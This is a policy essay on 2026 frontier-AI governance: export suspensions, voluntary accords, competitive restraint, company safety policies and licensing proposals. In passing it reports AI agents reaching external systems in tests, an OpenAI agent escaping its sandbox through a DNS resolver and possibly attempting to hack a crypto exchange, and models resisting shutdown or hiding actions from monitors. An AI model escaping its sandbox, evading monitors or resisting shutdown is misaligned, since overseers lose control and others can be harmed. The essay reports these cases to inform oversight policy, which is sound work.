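A government can be right to intervene but do it badly. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, Loveless gives the case for the June directive. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later, because they could lift an unnecessary suspension but could not undo the damage from an attack on a power grid.

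This argument is strongest when the suspension is short and the danger is specific to the suspended model. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, and the published tests suggest that attackers could have used other models for the same task. Officials may not have known this on 12 June, but they could have asked Anthropic and CAISI to run the comparison before sending the letter, unless they had reason to expect an attack within days.

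Some of the administration's critics also want the government to have authority over releases. *Transformer* argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears, but calls the June action the worst version of a licensing system because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

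### Dean Ball's criticism and proposals

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, had predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compares the dispute to a country with no drug regulator, where the government invites companies to submit drugs for voluntary review, then bans one indefinitely after a few patients go to hospital. Within weeks, the country goes from hardly any regulation to extremely strict regulation. The company in the comparison had skipped the voluntary review, but that part is doubtful, since Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government before the launch.

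Later that month, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball criticized the lack of a standard for approving releases. Nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, including the officials giving it, so Ball expected the officials to refuse every request for a general release. That prediction was too pessimistic, since they approved GPT-5.6 within weeks. His criticism still holds, because the public still did not know why GPT-5.6 had passed.

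Ball also described the drawbacks of delay. Developers recover much of their training costs in the few months before competitors catch up. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies will sell AI to the whole world, and sales to a hundred approved customers could not justify that spending. Developers also need many real users to learn which safeguards work. Ball thinks a bad outcome becomes more likely if only a few powerful organisations have the best models.

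Even so, Ball wrote that the administration was "not at all directionally wrong" to act on catastrophic risks, and that AI's progress, more than anyone's rhetoric, had forced it to. Ball proposes regulating the company instead of each model. States including California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Ball would make this a federal requirement and have private bodies of technical experts check that companies follow their frameworks, including when they use AI to build better AI. A federal agency would approve these bodies. Certification could be mandatory, or the government could reward it by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits or by buying only from them.

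This would avoid a decision on every release, and auditors could examine models that a company never sells. Private bodies could also pay scarce experts more than the government does. Ball acknowledges the obvious objection that companies would mostly be held to rules they had written themselves, but answers that developers currently know the most about good practice and that auditors could write common standards after a few years. Until then, a company could pass its audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The proposal would also suit the large developers, including Ball's future employer, better than customer-by-customer approval does.

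### The White House accord of 29 September

In September, the administration publicly endorsed self-policing. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord's name follows an order Trump signed the same day requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached external systems during tests.

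Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
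4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

None of these layers gives the auditor or the government a veto over a release. An auditor that finds a serious flaw reports it to a committee of the company's own board, which can still allow the release. Skipping an audit would break the company's promise but not the law. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

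Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text acknowledges that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is nonetheless more specific about supervision than the 2023 White House commitments, because it asks for an outside auditor and makes a board committee responsible for following up. The companies promised to police themselves, but the accord did not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export-control law, so the government could still take their models offline.

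### Later models

The government was still involved in October, when Anthropic and officials began jointly reviewing applicants for the company's most permissive cybersecurity tier. It is less clear whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 went through government review before release. In June, Anthropic had promised to give officials expanded early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. That promise would cover Fable 5.2 if it met that description, but the promise is not evidence that a review took place.

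The executive order does not require a developer or the government to announce a review or publish its result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a model's release alone whether officials approved it, reviewed it without objecting, or never reviewed it. By December no licensing law had replaced these arrangements, and Amodei was still asking for one that would let the government block a release through a defined process.

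## Whether restraint lasts when rivals do not join

A company that withholds a model alone bears the whole loss, but the benefit lasts only until someone else releases a model that can do the same harm. How long that takes depends on the number of rivals as well as how close they are. Suppose each rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of releasing an equally dangerous model. The developer can expect about 10 months before that happens if it has one rival, but only about two and a half if it has five. If four of the five agreed to wait too, the expected time would go back up to 10 months, and the benefit of the others' restraint would last only until the remaining company released such a model.

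The example assumes that rivals decide independently. In practice, a rival may hurry because the leader is waiting, or wait because the leader's warning has convinced it. Much of the disagreement about voluntary restraint concerns which reaction is more common.

### Racing to the bottom or to the top

Pressure from less careful rivals can undo a public promise. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018, after staff protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

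Amodei accepts that this pressure is real but thinks a "race to the top" can counteract it. Once a careful company publishes its safety methods, others can adopt them, and competition for recruits and customers gives them a reason to. Amodei thinks this works best when the careful company is also the leading one, because a leader has more influence over the rest. But he sees "a real tension" here, because a company that stays in front also speeds up the whole field.

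The spread of safety frameworks is some of the best evidence for this theory. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which also ties safeguards to a model's abilities. By February 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had frameworks too. But developers had another reason to write them besides Anthropic's example. According to Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, many leading developers had signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that called for such frameworks. It is hard to separate the influence of a competitor's example from government pressure.

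The more recent practice of giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, spread faster. Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, and the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry later that month. Several signatories had also just disclosed incidents, which gave them their own reasons to accept outside checks.

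Courts may put pressure on companies that lag behind. Wildeford notes that they often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A precaution that one developer adopts voluntarily can therefore become one that others risk being sued for omitting.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes how recruits spread good practices but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the companies they turn down a false idea of what recruits want. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that a leading company draws others into a race for capability as well as safety. If even the best current safety practice is inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the race for safety does not make up for the race for capability.

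Most of the practices known to have spread are documents, tests and access for evaluators, which cost far less than keeping a model off the market for months. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. There is much less evidence that its example has persuaded a rival to do the same.

A company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that if a company thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when the company gets there first, and only 60 per cent when someone else does, stopping would make a good outcome less likely. This is valid if the company is right about itself, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one. If they all do, they will all carry on, even though each would prefer a general slowdown.

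### How well companies have kept their promises

The most systematic evidence concerns the 2023 White House commitments, which seven companies made initially and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scores all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

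The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent. The companies did especially badly on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may guard its weights well but keep its methods private, partly to avoid helping thieves. But the public cannot tell such a company from one that has done nothing, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it scored only companies that had made them. A high score is not evidence of restraint in releasing models either, because the commitments did not require it.

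### What company policies allow when a rival is careless

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has always taken less careful developers into account. The first version, from 2023, said the company might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

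OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

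The reasoning behind both clauses is sound for a single decision, but when several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's last condition keeps its standards above that developer's, but not necessarily by much. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, though rivals seldom publish enough detail to tell.

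Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company used the third version of its policy to drop a pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

*Time*, in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), reported that under the new policy Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay therefore applies when Anthropic is ahead, and a company with a comfortable lead loses the least by waiting.

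Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", as the February version did.

People who had relied on the original pledge disagree about what it meant. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, recalled conversations in which Anthropic employees never said the policy depended on what other companies did. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version from inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start.

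Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining, so the weaker policy did not prevent restraint. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to predict what Anthropic will do.

### How much time a restriction buys

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by Britain's AI Security Institute. By early May, about a month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's hacking abilities, according to Axios.

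OpenAI then went beyond that level. The institute's latest results, published on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), show that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The newer models had some advantages, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, less than eight months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a competitor had models that could do something considerably harder.

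The restriction achieved more than one month of protection, because OpenAI's model was hosted and had its own safeguards. That protection ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For Mythos Preview, that would mean an open equivalent between October 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is rough because it is based on models in general, and the gap in hacking could be different. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that American companies' defences against distillation have begun to widen the gap.

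A delay in training gains much less time than it appears to. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay gains two to three days, though Lifland says the project thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small mainly because the rest of the company's research continues. Staff can still improve training methods and run experiments, then use what they learn when pretraining starts.

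Six weeks without a new AI model can set research back by only a few days. If the model would have made research 6 per cent faster, a number invented for illustration, then 42 days without it would mean about 2.5 days of lost progress. The group's own calculation is far more detailed, but it also depends on how much each new AI model speeds up work on the next.

A waiting period before a company uses a new AI model for research has more effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The table compares their results with Lifland's.

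| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Longer wait (60–90 days for Lifland, 60 for Gould and Bostock) | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

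Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than any company has promised. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. None of these measures comes close to a delay that long. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would slow the research itself.

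### Whether outsiders can check a company's judgement

A company that slows down hoping others will follow needs a way to know whether they have. The public also needs to know whether a company is right when it describes its risks as low. Anthropic's policy provides for risk reports and for outside experts to review them, though the company can redact the public versions.

METR reviewed one of these reports in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

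METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is the more worrying finding for anyone relying on voluntary restraint, because a company cannot hold back a model because of a danger it hasn't noticed. The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities also gets weaker with each new model.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with good access can therefore correct a company's account of itself. But METR could not require Anthropic to change anything, and the public has to rely on METR's description of the examples.

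Without inside access, outsiders usually learn of a problem only after it has reached the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about it. Transluce could not have found an incident that stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

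Newman and colleagues think that companies should not set the limits either. In March 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google itself had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help define intolerable risks. They doubt that industry bodies can substitute for these groups, because leading developers provide nearly all of the industry bodies' funding.

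### Why antitrust law may hinder an agreement

Developers could ease competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. If the leading developers all promised to delay their next models, customers would get new products later and could not turn to a competitor instead.

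A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to a slowdown could face criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

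The law allows other kinds of cooperation. Companies can lobby together for a statute. They can usually develop technical safety standards together, because courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down, even after seeing a rival do so. An offer to wait if a rival waits is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated mere invitations to collude as unlawful.

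In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. A waiver would remove one obstacle to coordination, but a few dominant companies could use it to protect themselves from competition. Limiting the waiver to published safety measures and having officials supervise it would reduce that risk.

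Sam Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down, but said on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. Altman explained that older frameworks, including OpenAI's own, had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. He was right that antitrust law does not prevent a company from adopting such a measure alone, but doing so does not stop its competitors from going faster.

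### OpenAI's pauses and its call for shared limits

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI companies might need to slow down as research became more automated and monitoring less reliable.

A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had tightened the security of its test environments only a month earlier.

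The company stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. According to Micah Carroll, who leads part of its preparedness work, it also stopped "all inference" for its most capable models, so nobody could run them. While it lasted, this was stricter than Anthropic's delay in November, which allowed other research to continue.

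OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The pause shows that a leading developer will stop for a time even if its rivals have not promised to do the same, at least after an embarrassing accident. It is weaker evidence that a company will stop when nothing has gone wrong, or for as long as a serious problem might require.

By October, OpenAI wanted developers to act collectively and governments to help. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government measures that would change companies' incentives and help them monitor one another and coordinate.

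On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so the company was not asking developers to stop competing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI argues that careful companies would fall behind without shared rules. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

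OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but developers would all have to use the same test text and account for differences in how their models divide it up. More seriously, further training can make a model much better at a particular task, such as hacking, without lowering its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss the kind of ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

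The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. It also raises again the antitrust problem that Altman had set aside in September, because a shared limit on capability is an agreement between competitors about what they will build. Its legality might depend on whether a court saw it as a safety standard or a restriction on output.

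Even a lawful agreement between American developers would not bind Chinese ones. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, American companies could together slow down by roughly that much before losing it. Amodei's plan therefore ends with an attempt to coordinate with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow without an international agreement.

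## How a licence to release a frontier model would work

A licensing law would bind every developer that sells in the country, including those that would never join a voluntary slowdown, and would not require competitors to agree with each other. The United States has no such law, but several proposals contain parts of one. This section follows the process from start to finish for a hypothetical company, Larch, that has trained a model, Larch 5, and wants to put it on general sale.

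### Which models need a licence

Larch first has to find out whether the law covers its model. In most proposals, this depends on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can work that out before anyone tests the model. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. If Larch 5 has a trillion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

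Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a plan published in June 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Larch 5 exceeds both compute thresholds.

Training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Larch could use answers from Larch 5 to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, yet the smaller model might keep much of the larger one's skill at hacking. Training methods also improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so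 dangerous models could fall below it until Congress changed the law.

Financial tests leave gaps too. The FRONTIER Act puts its heavier duties on developers with both high revenue and high spending, so a company that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt from them. Anthropic's plan would cover that company, because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

### The application

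In its application, Larch describes the model, the dangers it tested for and the safeguards it built. Legislators mainly have to decide when Larch must apply. If it applies just before release, it can use the model in-house for months without anyone's approval, but before training it cannot know what the model will be able to do. Amodei's principles for legislation, published on 30 November, include a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A licensing law could require a plan before training and test results before release.

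The authority gets most of its evidence from Larch, which might leave out its worst results. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would address this problem by letting outside evaluators see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

Legislators also have to decide when a changed model needs a new licence. Developers update their models often, so requiring approval for every update would leave Larch constantly waiting. But if no update needed approval, Larch could get a weak version approved and strengthen it afterwards. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", which can include publishing the weights. A licensing law could use the same test, so that approval of a hosted model would not cover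 releasing its weights.

### Testing by licensed evaluators

Anthropic's plan lists four dangers to test for: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. In an essay with the same title as the plan, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes and suggests that a government agency could run the tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. He says the government could instead authorise and inspect private evaluators, an arrangement known as a regulatory market.

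The FRONTIER Act describes such a market in detail. To get its own licence, an evaluator would have to submit a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The regulator would have to revoke the licence if the evaluator lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected. The evaluator could defend itself against that last charge by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored, so it would have a good reason to document the problems it finds.

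The weak point is that the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. An evaluator with a strict reputation may lose customers to a lenient one, and licensing limits this only if the regulator actually revokes licences. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October had no licensing and let evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers.

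Even honest testing leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 attempts to get past Larch 5's safeguards and all of them fail. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the public then makes 100,000 similar attempts a month, up to about 300 could work. The calculation optimistically assumes that attackers are no more inventive than the evaluators.

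### The decision

The authority now has to decide how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark for evaluators is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If B is the benefit of releasing the model, H is the harm from a disaster and p is the chance that release causes one, the model passes when

p < B/H

For rare and very large harms, the standard of proof can matter more than the quality of the tests. If a model would bring $2 billion of benefit but could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, the authority should refuse it when the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. If the law lets the authority refuse only when disaster is more likely than not, it has to approve a model with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, and accept $30 billion of expected harm for $2 billion of benefit.

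The bills set a much higher bar for stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk, such as a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft used nearly the same figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Imminence is a reasonable test for a model that millions of people already use, but it works poorly for a licence because a model that nobody outside the company can use seldom poses an imminent threat to the public.

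A review deadline also causes problems if the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an earlier framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, because it required developers to submit models to the government's testing centre, CAISI, but let them release a model if CAISI did not finish testing it in time. CAISI could not block a release even if it did finish. Letting developers release a model after a missed deadline means that an overworked agency approves models by default, but treating the missed deadline as a refusal keeps safe models off the market.

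### Conditions and monitoring

The authority can approve Larch 5 with conditions. It might let the public use the model through Larch's own service, restrict advanced hacking functions to vetted users and forbid Larch to publish the weights. A condition that requires a particular filter will be outdated once attackers learn to get round it. If the condition instead sets a result, such as blocking a fixed share of attacks in fresh monthly tests, Larch can change its methods, but someone must keep inventing new tests.

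After release, the authority needs to know when something goes wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a developer to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets round security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both rules depend on the developer noticing the incident. Amodei would also require every frontier company to do as Anthropic already does and accept embedded evaluators, who could spot problems the company had missed or preferred not to report.

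### Revocation and appeal

If criminals used Larch 5 to break into several hospitals three months after it went on sale, each bill would let the government respond in a different way.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, and renewing it would need a new finding. Each order would have to state what Larch must do to get the restriction lifted, which the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic did not do. Larch could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost Larch up to $10 million a day.

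The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after an incident such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Break-ins by criminals might not qualify, because the listed incidents mostly concern a model acting against its developer's or operator's intentions. Larch would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. Larch could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

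Who is harmed by a mistake depends on the procedure. If the order takes effect before the dispute is settled, a developer that did nothing wrong may lose its model's most profitable months. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the Commerce Department to win in court before it could stop a model, so a dangerous model could stay on sale during the case. Revocation can also hurt customers. A hospital that schedules operations with Larch 5 needs time to switch, and the AI Kill Switch Act sensibly directs officials to consider moving such users to an earlier version or a backup.

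### How close the proposals come to licensing

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards, alongside self-regulation and a regulator with power to punish violations. Neither proposal became law, and neither did a later bill in the U.S. Congress to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

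Most of the 2026 proposals would let the government block a release without making every developer wait for approval. This difference determines whether Larch 5 can be released when the authority is too busy or unsure to decide.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who could stop a release | Would a developer need approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Independent auditors | A new licensing agency | Yes |
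| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | The developer and outside experts | A regulator | Only if legislators chose licensing |
| Anthropic's plan, June 2026 | Independent evaluators | The government, if the risk is unacceptable | No, but testing is compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest developers | The commerce secretary, for imminent risks | No |
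| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Nobody, before release | The homeland security secretary, after an incident | No |
| OpenAI's request, September 2026 | Independent assessors | Depends on who runs its proposed "gates" | Possibly |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Agencies or third parties they license | The government, which could also block training and internal use | Close to it |

The FRONTIER Act therefore licenses evaluators, not models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also relies on private verifiers working under government supervision. If their checks failed to prevent a serious threat, the government would have to go to court to halt a model's development, internal use or release.

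Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it then went to two House committees. If it does not pass by early January 2027, it expires with the current Congress, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. One of Stanton's sources expects President Trump to veto AI regulation, so a licensing law would probably need votes from both parties to override him.

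### What the law already requires before release

California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require developers to disclose information, but not to get permission before releasing a model. In California, a large developer has to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. In September, California's governor signed two of four further bills that OpenAI had backed, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors.

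The EU supervises developers more closely. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, based mainly on the code, in which an imaginary developer identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. A company can launch a model without approval, but the Commission can require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

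China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, after officials approved it. But the assessment deals mainly with political and other forbidden content, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

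China may soon license some exports as well. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, app or API. By contrast, the American directive of June 2026 treated remote use as an export.

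### Whether licensing protects large companies

David Sacks, the White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies with many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it and a company with $100 million pays 20 per cent.

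Thresholds answer much of this objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator, and start-ups have far less than that. But the bill counts the original training run when it measures a modified model, so a small firm that adapts a very large open model might still have to publish a report on it. Exempting more small firms also means missing more small models, which can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

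Jeremy Howard's 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, argues that if only a few companies and governments can use the full models while everyone else gets restricted versions, those few gain an enormous advantage over the rest of society. Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, thinks people defend themselves better when they all have access to powerful tools. His objection applies especially to a law that licenses only release, because the developer can keep using an unlicensed model itself.

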